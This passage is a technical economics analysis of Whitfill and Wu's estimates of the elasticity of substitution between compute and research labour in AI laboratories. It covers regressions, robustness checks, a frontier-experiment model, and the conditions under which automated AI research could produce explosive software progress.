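Over the decade, the price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies used far more compute per employee. With a slope of 2.58, each halving of the relative price of compute goes with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. Because each unit then costs half as much relative to labour, spending on compute triples relative to spending on staff. This increase in compute's share of the research budget identifies compute and labour as substitutes. If they were complements, the share would have fallen.

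The standard error is 0.34. Whitfill and Wu also report a larger one, 0.66, from simulations that added random noise to each variable according to how unsure they were of the data. The noise was independent across variables, so the simulations don't cover an undercount that shrinks steadily as compute gets cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate in several ways. The last column of the table gives research effort when labour is multiplied by 1,000, compute is held constant and γ is one half.

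| Version | Observations | σ | Standard error | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27 | 2.58 | 0.34 | 330 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | 0.45 | 330 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | 0.56 | 300 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.31 | 340 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 160 |
| Compute price adjusted | 27 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 16 |

Leaving out 2024 barely changes the result, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems had begun to do some of the research by then. DeepMind has the most reliable wage data, and its data alone give a similar slope. This adds only limited support, because DeepMind supplies 11 of the 27 observations in the baseline. OpenAI supplies most of the others. Anthropic and DeepSeek have only two or three years of data each, too few to show much about changes over time.

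The estimate for 2020 onwards is much less certain. It is less than one standard error above 1, so the recent data are compatible with substitutes, complements or a Cobb-Douglas function. Fast hiring may be one reason for the lower slope. According to Whitfill and Wu's figures, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled every year from 2022 to 2024, which held down compute per employee. Many of the new employees probably worked on products, in which case compute per researcher rose faster and 1.49 is too low. Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately, would settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues would like the companies to publish them.

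### An estimate below 1

Adjusting the compute price lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the adjusted result as "qualitatively similar" to the baseline, but the most important qualitative question about σ is whether it is above or below 1. At 0.89, labour alone could never raise research effort more than about 325-fold (with γ at one half), while at 2.58 there is no limit. A thousandfold rise in labour would add about a twentieth as much research effort as in the baseline. The adjusted estimate is only one standard error below 1, so it doesn't show that compute and labour are complements. But if a reasonable change in one price series can move σ this far, Whitfill and Wu have not shown that the two are substitutes either.

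The paper doesn't explain the adjustment, but the result matches the 0.89 (standard error 0.10) that Whitfill gave in an online comment. Readers had suggested that better algorithms reduce the cost of experiments as well as the cost of running AI systems. If so, compute for experiments became cheaper much faster than chip rents show. Whitfill therefore replaced the price ratio w/r with wA/r, where A is algorithmic efficiency, and assumed that A doubles every eight months.

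The idea is sensible, but Whitfill's equation leaves out a term. If algorithms make compute more productive, the company chooses its amount of *effective* compute, A × K, at an effective price of r/A. The earlier derivation then gives

ln(AK/H) = constant + σ ln(wA/r)

or, with physical compute on the left,

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(wA/r) − ln A

The comment's equation has ln(K/H) on the left and no ln A on the right. The Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, shows why Whitfill's equation can't be correct. In that case a company always spends the same share of its budget on compute, so K/H depends only on w/r and better algorithms don't change it. In Whitfill's equation, doubling A would double K/H.

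Putting the missing term back moves σ above 1 again. Spending on effective compute equals spending on physical compute, because the price falls by a factor of A and the quantity rises by the same factor. Compute's share of the budget in the data therefore still grows as compute gets cheaper, which requires a σ above 1. The adjustment makes the fall in price larger, so the same change in spending implies a σ closer to 1.

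The two published estimates are enough to work out roughly how much weaker. If all the series grew at steady rates, the adjusted price ratio must have grown about 2.9 times as fast as the original one (2.58/0.89). The baseline σ exceeds 1 by 1.58. Dividing that excess by 2.9 gives about 0.54, so the corrected σ is about 1.5. This figure also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill's eight-month doubling time means about 2.8-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold, for small models, to 10-fold. At 1.5-fold a year the corrected σ would be about 1.9, and at 10-fold about 1.3.

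So the adjustment still matters, though less than the published figure suggests. Compute and labour remain substitutes, but a σ of 1.3 or 1.5 is close enough to 1 that other errors in the data could push it below 1.

### Wages from outside the laboratories

High wages may go with heavy use of compute for reasons unrelated to substitution. Whitfill and Wu give the example of an advance that makes AI researchers more productive. Companies would compete harder for them, which would raise wages, and each researcher could also use more compute. Wages and compute per researcher would then rise together even if no company had replaced any labour with compute.

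The amount of compute can also affect wages and rents. When a laboratory gets a large new computing cluster, each researcher can achieve more, so the laboratory is willing to pay more to hire and keep people, which makes the estimated σ too high. Demand for chips pushes the estimate down, because laboratories that all want more compute at the same time drive up rents. This makes the price of compute appear to fall less just when compute per employee is rising fastest.

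To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects a company's mix of inputs only through the relative price of labour. They chose the general wage level for skilled workers in each company's area, converted at current exchange rates. A rise in pay across London makes DeepMind's researchers more expensive, but it probably doesn't change how AI research works. Oberfield and Raval used local wages in their study of factories for much the same reason.

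The instrument gives a σ of 2.77, close to the baseline. It also predicts the price ratio very well. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 125, and economists generally worry when it is below about 10.

The instrument's strength is suspicious, however. Most of the movement in w/r comes from the falling price of compute, and wages in London or San Francisco have almost no influence on the price of chips. Local wages probably predict the ratio so well because both rose over the decade. Almost anything else that rose steadily from 2014 to 2024, such as house prices, would have passed the same test. Oberfield and Raval avoided this problem by comparing factories in different places in the same year. Whitfill and Wu's regression has a separate constant for each company but none for each year, so it mostly compares early years with late ones, and the instrument doesn't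 remove the effects of whatever else changed in between.

With more companies, economists could add a constant for each year. This would remove the effect of everything that affected all the laboratories equally, including most of the fall in chip prices. The estimate would then depend on whether laboratories facing higher wages than their rivals in the same year also used more compute per employee. But there are only four laboratories, two are in San Francisco, and one has only two years of data, so almost no variation would be left from which to estimate the elasticity.

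### What four companies can establish

Whitfill and Wu cluster their standard errors by company. This allows for the likelihood that the errors in OpenAI's figures for 2021 and 2022 are similar, so nine years of OpenAI data count for less than nine independent observations. But clustering is only reliable with many clusters, usually several dozen. With four companies, it tends to make estimates look more precise than they are.

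The baseline's standard error of 0.34 would ordinarily give a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.3. A common correction for having only four clusters widens the interval, which then runs from 1.5 to 3.7 and is still above 1. Applying the same correction to the larger standard error of 0.66, which includes uncertainty about the data, gives an interval from 0.5 to 4.7. At the bottom of that range, a thousandfold rise in labour would only double research effort.

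Even these intervals depend on the four companies being independent, and they aren't. They buy chips from largely the same market, hire from the same pool of researchers and read one another's papers. When ChatGPT attracted heavy investment to the whole industry, all four could suddenly afford far more compute. The data therefore provide less evidence than four independent histories would.

The regression also treats the wage as the full cost of labour. A laboratory that triples its staff in a year has to train the new people and find managers for them, and it may not find enough good candidates at a normal salary. It might then buy chips even though it would have preferred to hire researchers at the recorded wage. If hiring became harder over the decade, labour's true cost rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ is too high.

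Like the manufacturing data, the regression can show the effect of adding ordinary workers, but not the effect of adding much faster or smarter ones.

### Cheaper compute or larger models

The greatest difficulty is that AI companies had a reason besides price to use more compute. Between 2014 and 2024 they learned that larger models trained on more data were reliably better, and investors gave them the money to build such models. A researcher who works on large models needs more compute than one who works on small models, whatever chips cost. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified this problem, in which a change in technology looks the same as a response to prices.

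For example, suppose that compute halves in price relative to wages every year and the true σ is 0.5. The lower price alone would raise compute per employee by 41% a year. If the move to larger models raised it a further 4.2-fold each year, the total increase would be sixfold, and the regression would give a σ of 2.58. The data would look the same if σ really were 2.58 and the lower price had caused the whole increase. A 4.2-fold annual rise is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

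*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises a similar objection to historical estimates of the returns to research. Software and compute improved together, so some of the gains that economists attribute to software may have been possible only because compute was growing. Its example is the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which produces large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute and relatively small gains with little. Such a discovery also distorts the estimate of σ, because it makes an extra chip worth more to a laboratory at any price.

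Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these problems, including the small number of companies, the unreliable data and how much of the variation comes from the growth of training runs. They planned to follow the paper with randomised trials and estimates of φ and λ. In September 2026 they published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham and six others. It offers no new estimate of σ and calls their 2025 findings "inconclusive". Apart from data quality, the main reason it gives is that nobody knows whether a laboratory needs more experimental compute as its training runs get larger.

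## The same data with frontier-scale experiments: compute and labour as complements

In their second model, Whitfill and Wu assume that larger training runs require more experimental compute. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or even make it worse. If so, a laboratory training a model with 100 times as much compute as its last one also needs much larger experiments, and chips that once ran hundreds of useful tests will run only a few.

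The scarce input in this model is therefore the number of frontier experiments, those at or near the scale of the largest current training runs. Whitfill and Wu define it as

E = x × K/K_tra

where K is experimental compute and K_tra is training compute. The factor x measures how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what would happen at full size. Suppose a laboratory has equal amounts of experimental and training compute. If it has to run every test at full size, x is 1 and it can run one experiment. If it can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000 and it can run 1,000. Better algorithms don't change E, because they reduce the cost of the experiments and of the final training run by the same factor.

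### The new regression

A frontier experiment uses K_tra/x units of compute, so it costs r × K_tra/x, where r is the price of a unit of compute. If the company again chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, with wage w and staff H, the CES formula gives

ln(E/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w × x/(r × K_tra))

Substituting the definition of E and rearranging gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

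ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln K_tra

The constant includes x, so x doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays the same over time. Only the last term, which controls for training compute, differs from the baseline regression. If σ is 0, compute per employee rises in proportion to training compute, regardless of prices. If σ is 1, the last term disappears and the two models agree.

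With this addition, the estimate of σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, because a cost-minimising company would never use more labour per experiment when wages rise. But the estimate is within one standard error of zero, so Whitfill and Wu conclude that frontier experiments and labour are close to perfect complements. If they are perfect complements, a million AI researchers would add nothing to research effort unless the laboratory could also run more experiments.

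The 95% confidence interval for the elasticity, corrected for having only four companies, reaches 0.46. Even at 0.46, with γ at one half, unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 80%. But Whitfill and Wu also report a standard error of 0.42 that allows for uncertainty in the data, which extends the interval to 1.2. At that elasticity, a thousandfold rise in labour would raise research effort about 90-fold.

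| Version | σ in the baseline model | σ with frontier experiments | Standard error of the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 | 0.46 |
| Compute price adjusted | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

The frontier estimates all point to compute and labour being complements, and adjusting the compute price for better algorithms barely changes them. But the local wage instrument is much weaker than before, with its F-statistic falling from 125 to 9.9, just below the usual threshold. Local wages add much less predictive power once the regression includes training compute, which also rose over the decade. This supports the suspicion that local wages predicted the price ratio mainly because both were rising.

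### Cheaper compute, dearer experiments

The two models give different results because raw compute became cheaper relative to wages while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose that over 18 months compute halves in price relative to wages, training runs and a company's research compute both grow eightfold, and the company's staff grows by a third. Its compute per employee then rises sixfold. These figures match the baseline slope of 2.58 and fourfold annual growth in training compute, the low end of the range that Cunningham and colleagues report.

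| | Input measured as raw compute | Input measured as frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit relative to wages | halves | quadruples |
| Units per employee | up sixfold | down 25% |
| Spending relative to spending on staff | triples | triples |
| Implied σ | 2.58 | 0.21 |

The company buys the same chips in both columns, so its spending is the same. It spends a growing share of its budget on an input that is getting cheaper in the first column, as firms do with substitutes, and more expensive in the second, as they do with complements.

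The second column also shows how σ can be low even though compute's share of spending grew as chips got cheaper. If AI companies need frontier experiments, they have to spend far more on chips to keep running the same number. Davidson made this point in reply to a reader of the article on compute bottlenecks and called this version of the CES model the more plausible one.

### An estimate from headcounts alone

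The worked example gives 0.21, while the regression gives −0.10. The estimates differ because Whitfill and Wu built their data on the assumption that research compute is one third of training compute, which keeps the number of frontier experiments constant at x/3.

Training compute also ends up on both sides of the regression. The left-hand side, ln(K/H), becomes ln K_tra − ln 3 − ln H. Moving ln K_tra to the right and reversing the signs gives

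ln H = constant − σ ln(w/r) + σ ln K_tra

Whitfill and Wu don't write the equation this way, but it follows from their model and their one-third ratio, and both forms of the regression give the same estimate from the price ratio. Research compute drops out of the equation, so only the number of staff is left to explain. An estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, a company had 0.1% more staff when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute.

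The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, up from 86% in the baseline. This close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because it comes largely from training compute appearing on both sides of the regression.

If σ were 0, both terms after the constant would disappear and each company's staff would never change, because with perfect complements and a fixed number of experiments there is no reason to hire more people. But OpenAI and Anthropic hired very quickly. Perfect complements are therefore possible only if the number of frontier experiments also grew, which contradicts the one-third ratio, or if the new employees didn't do research.

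This contradiction can go unnoticed in the regression, which estimates the two coefficients separately although the model requires them to be equal and opposite. Whitfill and Wu take the first coefficient as their estimate of σ and don't report the second. The worked example does make the two equal and opposite, by treating all the growth in staff as a response to the rising price of experiments. If training compute grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold, the same calculation would give a σ of 0.36 instead of 0.21. With γ at one half, unlimited labour would then raise research effort by about 50% instead of 20%, so compute would still be a severe bottleneck.

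The negative sign probably reflects steady hiring. Staff numbers and the price ratio both tend to rise fairly smoothly, but measured training compute jumps when a company publishes a large model and stays flat when it publishes none. A regression will then attribute much of the growth in staff to the price ratio. Because σ is the price ratio's coefficient with its sign reversed, the estimate can come out too low whatever the true elasticity is. The most negative estimate, −0.77, comes from the sample that starts in 2020, which gives the most weight to the years of very fast hiring.

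### How much goes to final training runs

Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that their frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute changed a lot. Their ratio of one third comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two. The $1 billion was also a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. The ratio would then be two thirds, even with OpenAI's own division between research and training.

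A more serious problem is that OpenAI's "training" category covers much more than the final runs of released models. Epoch AI estimated the cost of those runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. For smaller models such as GPT-4o, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into dollars. It put the total for all the final runs at about $500 million, a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

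But Whitfill and Wu's training compute covers only the final runs of published models, and they multiplied it by a ratio that describes a much broader quantity. Denain and Cheryl Wu later reported better figures for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their compute spending before going public. The last column of the table follows from the proportions they report.

| | Final runs' share of R&D compute | Other R&D compute for each unit in final runs |
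|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu's assumption | 75% | 0.33 |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 3.4 |

The spending data therefore imply a ratio between 10 and 28 times higher than Whitfill and Wu assumed. Part of this gap isn't real, because some of the other R&D compute doesn't go to experiments, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. But even if a dollar spent on experiments bought only half as many operations as a dollar spent on final training, OpenAI's ratio would be about 5.

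The differences between the companies are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's. Denain and Wu found inconclusive evidence on whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't.

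As in the baseline model, an error that stays the same every year wouldn't change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changes over time could. The new figures cover only one period for each company, so they can't show whether the ratio changed. It has probably changed since then. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

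If we extend the worked example to a decade and suppose that the ratio of experimental compute to final-run compute fell tenfold between 2014 and 2024, σ in the frontier model would be 0.46 instead of 0.21. The same shrinking undercount would lower the baseline estimate to about 2.1. If the ratio rose tenfold instead, σ in the frontier model would be about 0. For σ to reach 1, the ratio would have to have fallen about 1,500-fold. The exact estimate is therefore unreliable, but if the frontier model is right, the conclusion that compute and labour are complements could hold despite large errors in the ratio.

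### Choosing between the models

When Whitfill and Wu first posted their results online, they said they would choose the frontier model if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute as a control should not change the coefficient on the price ratio, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck, though they changed their minds only modestly because the data were poor. They also cautioned that an extra control can make an estimate worse if both models are wrong. The published paper keeps the argument but no longer states a preference, and it notes that the baseline has relatively better data.

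The argument is weaker than it sounds because research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so any error in measuring training compute appears on both sides of the regression. The control can then absorb much of the variation and change the coefficient substantially, even if the baseline model is correct. A proper test would need independent figures for research compute.

The baseline assumes that the compute needed for a useful experiment doesn't grow with training runs, and the frontier model assumes that it grows in proportion. The truth may also lie in between. In the worked example, training compute grows eightfold. If the compute needed for a useful experiment grew with the square root of training compute, each experiment would become 2.8 times as large and 41% more expensive relative to wages, but the company would run about twice as many per employee. No positive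 elasticity can explain why a company buys relatively more of an input that has become relatively more expensive, so something else must have changed, such as the value of experiments or the money available from investors. The two models give such different answers partly because both assume that prices explain the whole trend.

Direct evidence about how research works also supports an intermediate view. Scale matters, because extra chips would probably have stopped helping long ago if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet. But experiments below the frontier are useful too, because discoveries made on small models can carry over to large ones. For example, developers still use the transformer, introduced in 2017, in models trained with vastly more compute.

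Perfect complements also have the strange implication that a company whose employees worked at a tenth of normal speed would have no use for 90% of its chips. Davidson considers a thought experiment like this the strongest argument against the frontier model, because the company could still use the spare chips to search automatically through possible architectures or to run all its experiments at a larger scale. But Davidson doesn't think it refutes the model, because a defender could accept the implication.

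### A decade of scarcer frontier experiments

In the Forethought article, Davidson objects that the frontier argument "proves too much". The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

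Cunningham and colleagues report that the total computing power of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate and the four- to fivefold annual growth in the size of training runs had both held for a decade, the number of possible frontier experiments would have fallen by a factor of roughly 7 to 64. Chip growth may now be slower, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

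If the elasticity is low, a fall like this should have greatly reduced research effort. Suppose the number of frontier experiments fell to a tenth while research staff grew sevenfold. With γ at one half, research effort would fall to a fifth of its starting level if σ is 0.5, and to a tenth if σ is close to 0. Yet estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about threefold a year.

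Whitfill and Wu's own assumption of a constant number of frontier experiments leads to a similar problem. If σ is 0, research effort was constant too. Steady progress with constant effort requires φ to be 1, which means that ideas did not get harder to find, whereas most of the literature assumes that they do. Anyone who accepts both a σ near 0 and a constant number of experiments must either reject the assumption that ideas get harder to find or argue that progress slowed down.

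One weakness of the objection is that the worldwide number of experiments may matter less than the number each laboratory can run, since the leading companies share few of their results. Suppose a laboratory once spent $1 million on a final training run and another $1 million on 1,000 experiments, each a thousandth of that size. If it now spends $100 million on the final run and $100 million on experiments, it can still run 1,000 at the same relative scale. Davidson has the impression, though not confidently, that companies expanded their largest training runs faster than their total compute.

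The other weakness is that measured progress may be a poor guide to the number of discoveries. Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress may come from better data and a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale. If so, efficiency could have kept improving as training runs grew, even if researchers were testing fewer new ideas at the frontier.

Davidson's other reply is that laboratories might not need near-frontier experiments, because they could extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. This would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's notation, but they treat x as a constant, which assumes that AI systems will be no better at extrapolating than humans are. Learning more from small experiments is one of the main ways labour could replace compute. Suppose a million AI researchers found a way to learn as much from experiments at 1/10,000 of frontier scale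 as humans do at 1/1,000. The same chips would run ten times as many useful experiments. Research effort could then rise tenfold even if σ in the frontier model were exactly 0, provided there was enough labour to run the experiments.

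## Explosive growth when better software also makes experiments cheaper

The ceilings on research effort in the earlier sections all depend on the assumption that a laboratory can run only a fixed number of experiments. But better software may reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI labour. If researchers find a way to get the same capability from half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on its inference chips and may be able to test twice as many ideas on its other chips. Neither input then limits the other, so a software explosion could happen even if compute and labour are complements.

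When Whitfill and Wu first posted their results online, readers objected that better software also makes experiments cheaper, so the number of experiments need not stay fixed while A grows. This objection also undermines their baseline estimate of σ, which falls from 2.58 to 0.89, or to about 1.5 with the corrected equation, when the price of compute is adjusted for better algorithms. Their frontier estimate barely changes.

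### When both inputs grow together

In the original model, A multiplies only the number of AI researchers. If it also multiplies the number of experiments, and AI systems do all the research, the idea production equation becomes

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(A × K, A × K_inf/c)^λ

The CES function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. A can therefore come outside the function:

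F(A × K, A × K_inf/c) = A × F(K, K_inf/c)

K and K_inf are fixed amounts of hardware, so the remaining F is a constant. The equation then simplifies to

dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + λ)

Growth is explosive if φ + λ is above 1. If φ is below 1, this means that the returns to research, r, are above 1. In the original model, this condition applied only when compute and labour were substitutes. Here, the elasticity of substitution affects the constant, and so the initial speed of research, but not whether progress accelerates.

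In the laboratory with high returns (φ = 0.7, λ = 0.8), each doubling of A eventually took 23% longer than the last when K was fixed and σ was 0.71. If the compute needed for experiments falls at the same rate as the compute needed for AI labour, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. The laboratory with low returns (φ = 0.5, λ = 0.4) still slows down, because ideas get harder to find faster than its resources grow.

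Growth can be explosive even if the number of experiments grows more slowly than labour. Suppose that when A doubles, the laboratory can run 2^s times as many experiments, where s is between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input eventually limits research effort, which then grows in proportion to A^s. Explosive growth therefore requires φ + λs > 1, or s > 1/r when φ is below 1. The laboratory with high returns has an r of 2.7, so s must be above 0.375, which means each doubling of A has to allow at least 30% more experiments.

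There is good reason to think s is below 1. Most experiments involve training a model, while AI researchers run on models that are already trained. A faster way to run trained models therefore lets the same compute support more AI researchers, but it may do little for experiments. This difference could shrink if laboratories use more of their experimental compute to generate data with existing models.

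Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for some experiments but not others. If researchers need to test an idea on a model with a certain level of capability, better algorithms let them do it with less compute. But if they need to know what happens in a training run of 10^22 operations, the test takes 10^22 operations however good the algorithms are.

### Two kinds of efficiency

The online discussion went on to a model with separate technologies for experiments and labour. A_exp is the efficiency of the software that experiments use, and A_cog is the efficiency of the software that runs AI researchers. Each has its own φ, but both depend on the same research effort:

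dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp × F(A_exp × K, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog × F(A_exp × K, A_cog × K_inf)^λ

If σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows as fast as the faster-growing input, so growth is explosive if either φ_exp + λ or φ_cog + λ is above 1.

If σ is below 1, the slower-growing input limits research effort, so the number of AI researchers explodes only if both sums are above 1. The exception is the implausible case where φ_cog itself is above 1 and even a fixed human staff could cause an explosion. Otherwise, the elasticity decides the outcome only when just one of the sums is above 1. Someone who thinks the returns to research are high for both kinds of software can expect an explosion without having a view on σ.

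These are conditions for growth to infinity in finite time, and progress can be extremely fast even when they don't hold. For example, if φ_cog is exactly 1 and φ_exp + λ is exactly 1, A_exp grows exponentially, and so does the growth rate of A_cog.

### Feedback among several technologies

Davidson and colleagues solved a more general version of this problem, in which progress in each research area can make research in the others more productive. Their condition for progress to accelerate by itself uses a matrix of elasticities, where each entry is the percentage rise in the speed of progress in one technology when the level of another rises by 1%. As Cunningham and colleagues restate the result, the condition is met when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

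Suppose a laboratory has two technologies, software for experiments and software for AI labour, with σ = 1, γ = 0.5, λ = 0.5, φ_exp = 0.3 and φ_cog = 0.7. Software for experiments can't explode by itself, because φ_exp + λ is 0.8, which is below 1. Software for AI labour could, because φ_cog + λ is 1.2. A 1% rise in either technology raises research effort by 0.5%, which speeds up progress in both by 0.25%. Adding the direct effect of each φ gives a matrix with 0.55 and 0.95 on the diagonal and 0.25 in the other two entries.

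| | Effect of a 1% rise in A_exp | Effect of a 1% rise in A_cog |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress in A_exp | 0.55% | 0.25% |
| Speed of progress in A_cog | 0.25% | 0.95% |

The eigenvalues μ solve (0.55 − μ)(0.95 − μ) = 0.25 × 0.25, and the larger one is 1.07. Suppose A_cog rises by 1% and A_exp by 0.48%. The matrix implies that progress in A_cog becomes 1.07% faster and progress in A_exp 0.51% faster. Each speed rises by 1.07 times as much, in percentage terms, as the technology itself, so both growth rates increase. Studying the two feedback loops separately would miss the explosion, because neither 0.55 nor 0.95 is above 1.

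In this model, each technology has its own returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), which are 0.71 for experiments and 1.67 for labour. At σ = 1, the eigenvalue condition for explosive growth holds exactly when the average of these returns, weighted by γ and 1 − γ, is above 1. The average here is 1.19. The next table applies this test to other combinations, with γ at one half.

| Returns for AI labour | Returns for experiments | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
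|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 1.67 | explosive | explosive | explosive |
| 1.67 | 0.71 | not explosive | explosive | explosive |
| 1.67 | 0 (experiments never get cheaper) | not explosive | not explosive | explosive |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | not explosive | not explosive | not explosive |

The third row is Whitfill and Wu's original model, where better software helps only labour.

When σ isn't 1, the weights in the average change with the mix of inputs. If the inputs are complements, the weight moves towards the scarcer one. In the example, the average falls to 1 when the weight on experiments reaches 0.7. If σ is 0.71, that happens once the number of AI researchers has grown about eight times as much as the number of experiments. The laboratory could therefore accelerate for a while before the slow improvement in experiments stopped the acceleration.

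Davidson and colleagues' model also includes sectors outside software, and higher economic output funds more research. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, they fully automated software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. This process is broader than a software explosion because the model doesn't hold hardware constant. A low σ is less of an obstacle when the economy can make more chips in response to a shortage.

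### If only frontier experiments count

The argument that both inputs grow doesn't work in Whitfill and Wu's frontier model. Better software multiplies the value of experimental and training compute alike, so the number of frontier experiments is

E = x × (A × K)/(A × K_tra) = x × K/K_tra

A cancels out, so with a fixed division of compute the laboratory can never run more frontier experiments. If frontier experiments and labour are complements, as the estimate of −0.10 suggests, explosive growth again requires φ to be above 1.

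Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its final run. If software becomes ten times as efficient and the laboratory uses the gain to build a more capable model, each experiment still takes a thousandth of the final run's compute, so the laboratory can still run only 1,000 experiments.

However, a laboratory could keep building models that are only as capable as the old ones. Each experiment would then need a tenth of the compute, so the laboratory could run 10,000. It could also run more AI researchers, because each needs less compute, but they would be no more capable. Once it had an enormous workforce, it could have them work on superintelligence, or train a much larger model with the new algorithms.

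This could work for some time but not indefinitely, because there is presumably a limit to how small a model of a given capability can be. The last step is also risky, because the laboratory would be relying on algorithms developed in small training runs to work in a large one. Such algorithms often fail at larger scale, which is the reason for the frontier model.

### Gains that depend on scale

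Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how much less compute experiments now need. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found that most of this gain exists only for large training runs.

The researchers first trained a small transformer and changed one modern component at a time, such as the activation function or the way the model encodes word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes combined, including the switch to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

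The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. By contrast, the other improvements they tested saved about the same percentage of compute at every scale.

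Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. The same 11 years of discoveries may have made a training run of 10^16 operations only about 20 times more efficient.

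The total is very uncertain, because the extrapolation goes far beyond any model the team trained. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put it at 6,930. But in all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

These figures give a rough value for s. Suppose AI researchers run on models trained at the 2023 scale, experiments use 10^16 operations each, and the compute needed to run a model has fallen at the same rate as the compute needed to train one. Labour would then need 3,360 times less compute and experiments 20 times less, which makes s about 0.37. That is almost exactly the minimum for the laboratory with high returns, and an explosion with complements would be impossible at any r below 2.7.

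Better software helps larger experiments more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the study, which imply that the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 155-fold at 10^18 operations and 21,400-fold at the frontier. Those figures would put s at about 0.5, so r would have to be above 2 for explosive growth.

The true gap could be even wider. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies in which the advantage grew with compute, reaching 7-fold and 20-fold at large scale.

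Scale also affects which discoveries researchers make. An idea that will yield a 100-fold gain at the frontier may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. This supports the frontier model, because it suggests that many small experiments would miss the most valuable ideas.

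### What researchers might find with fixed compute

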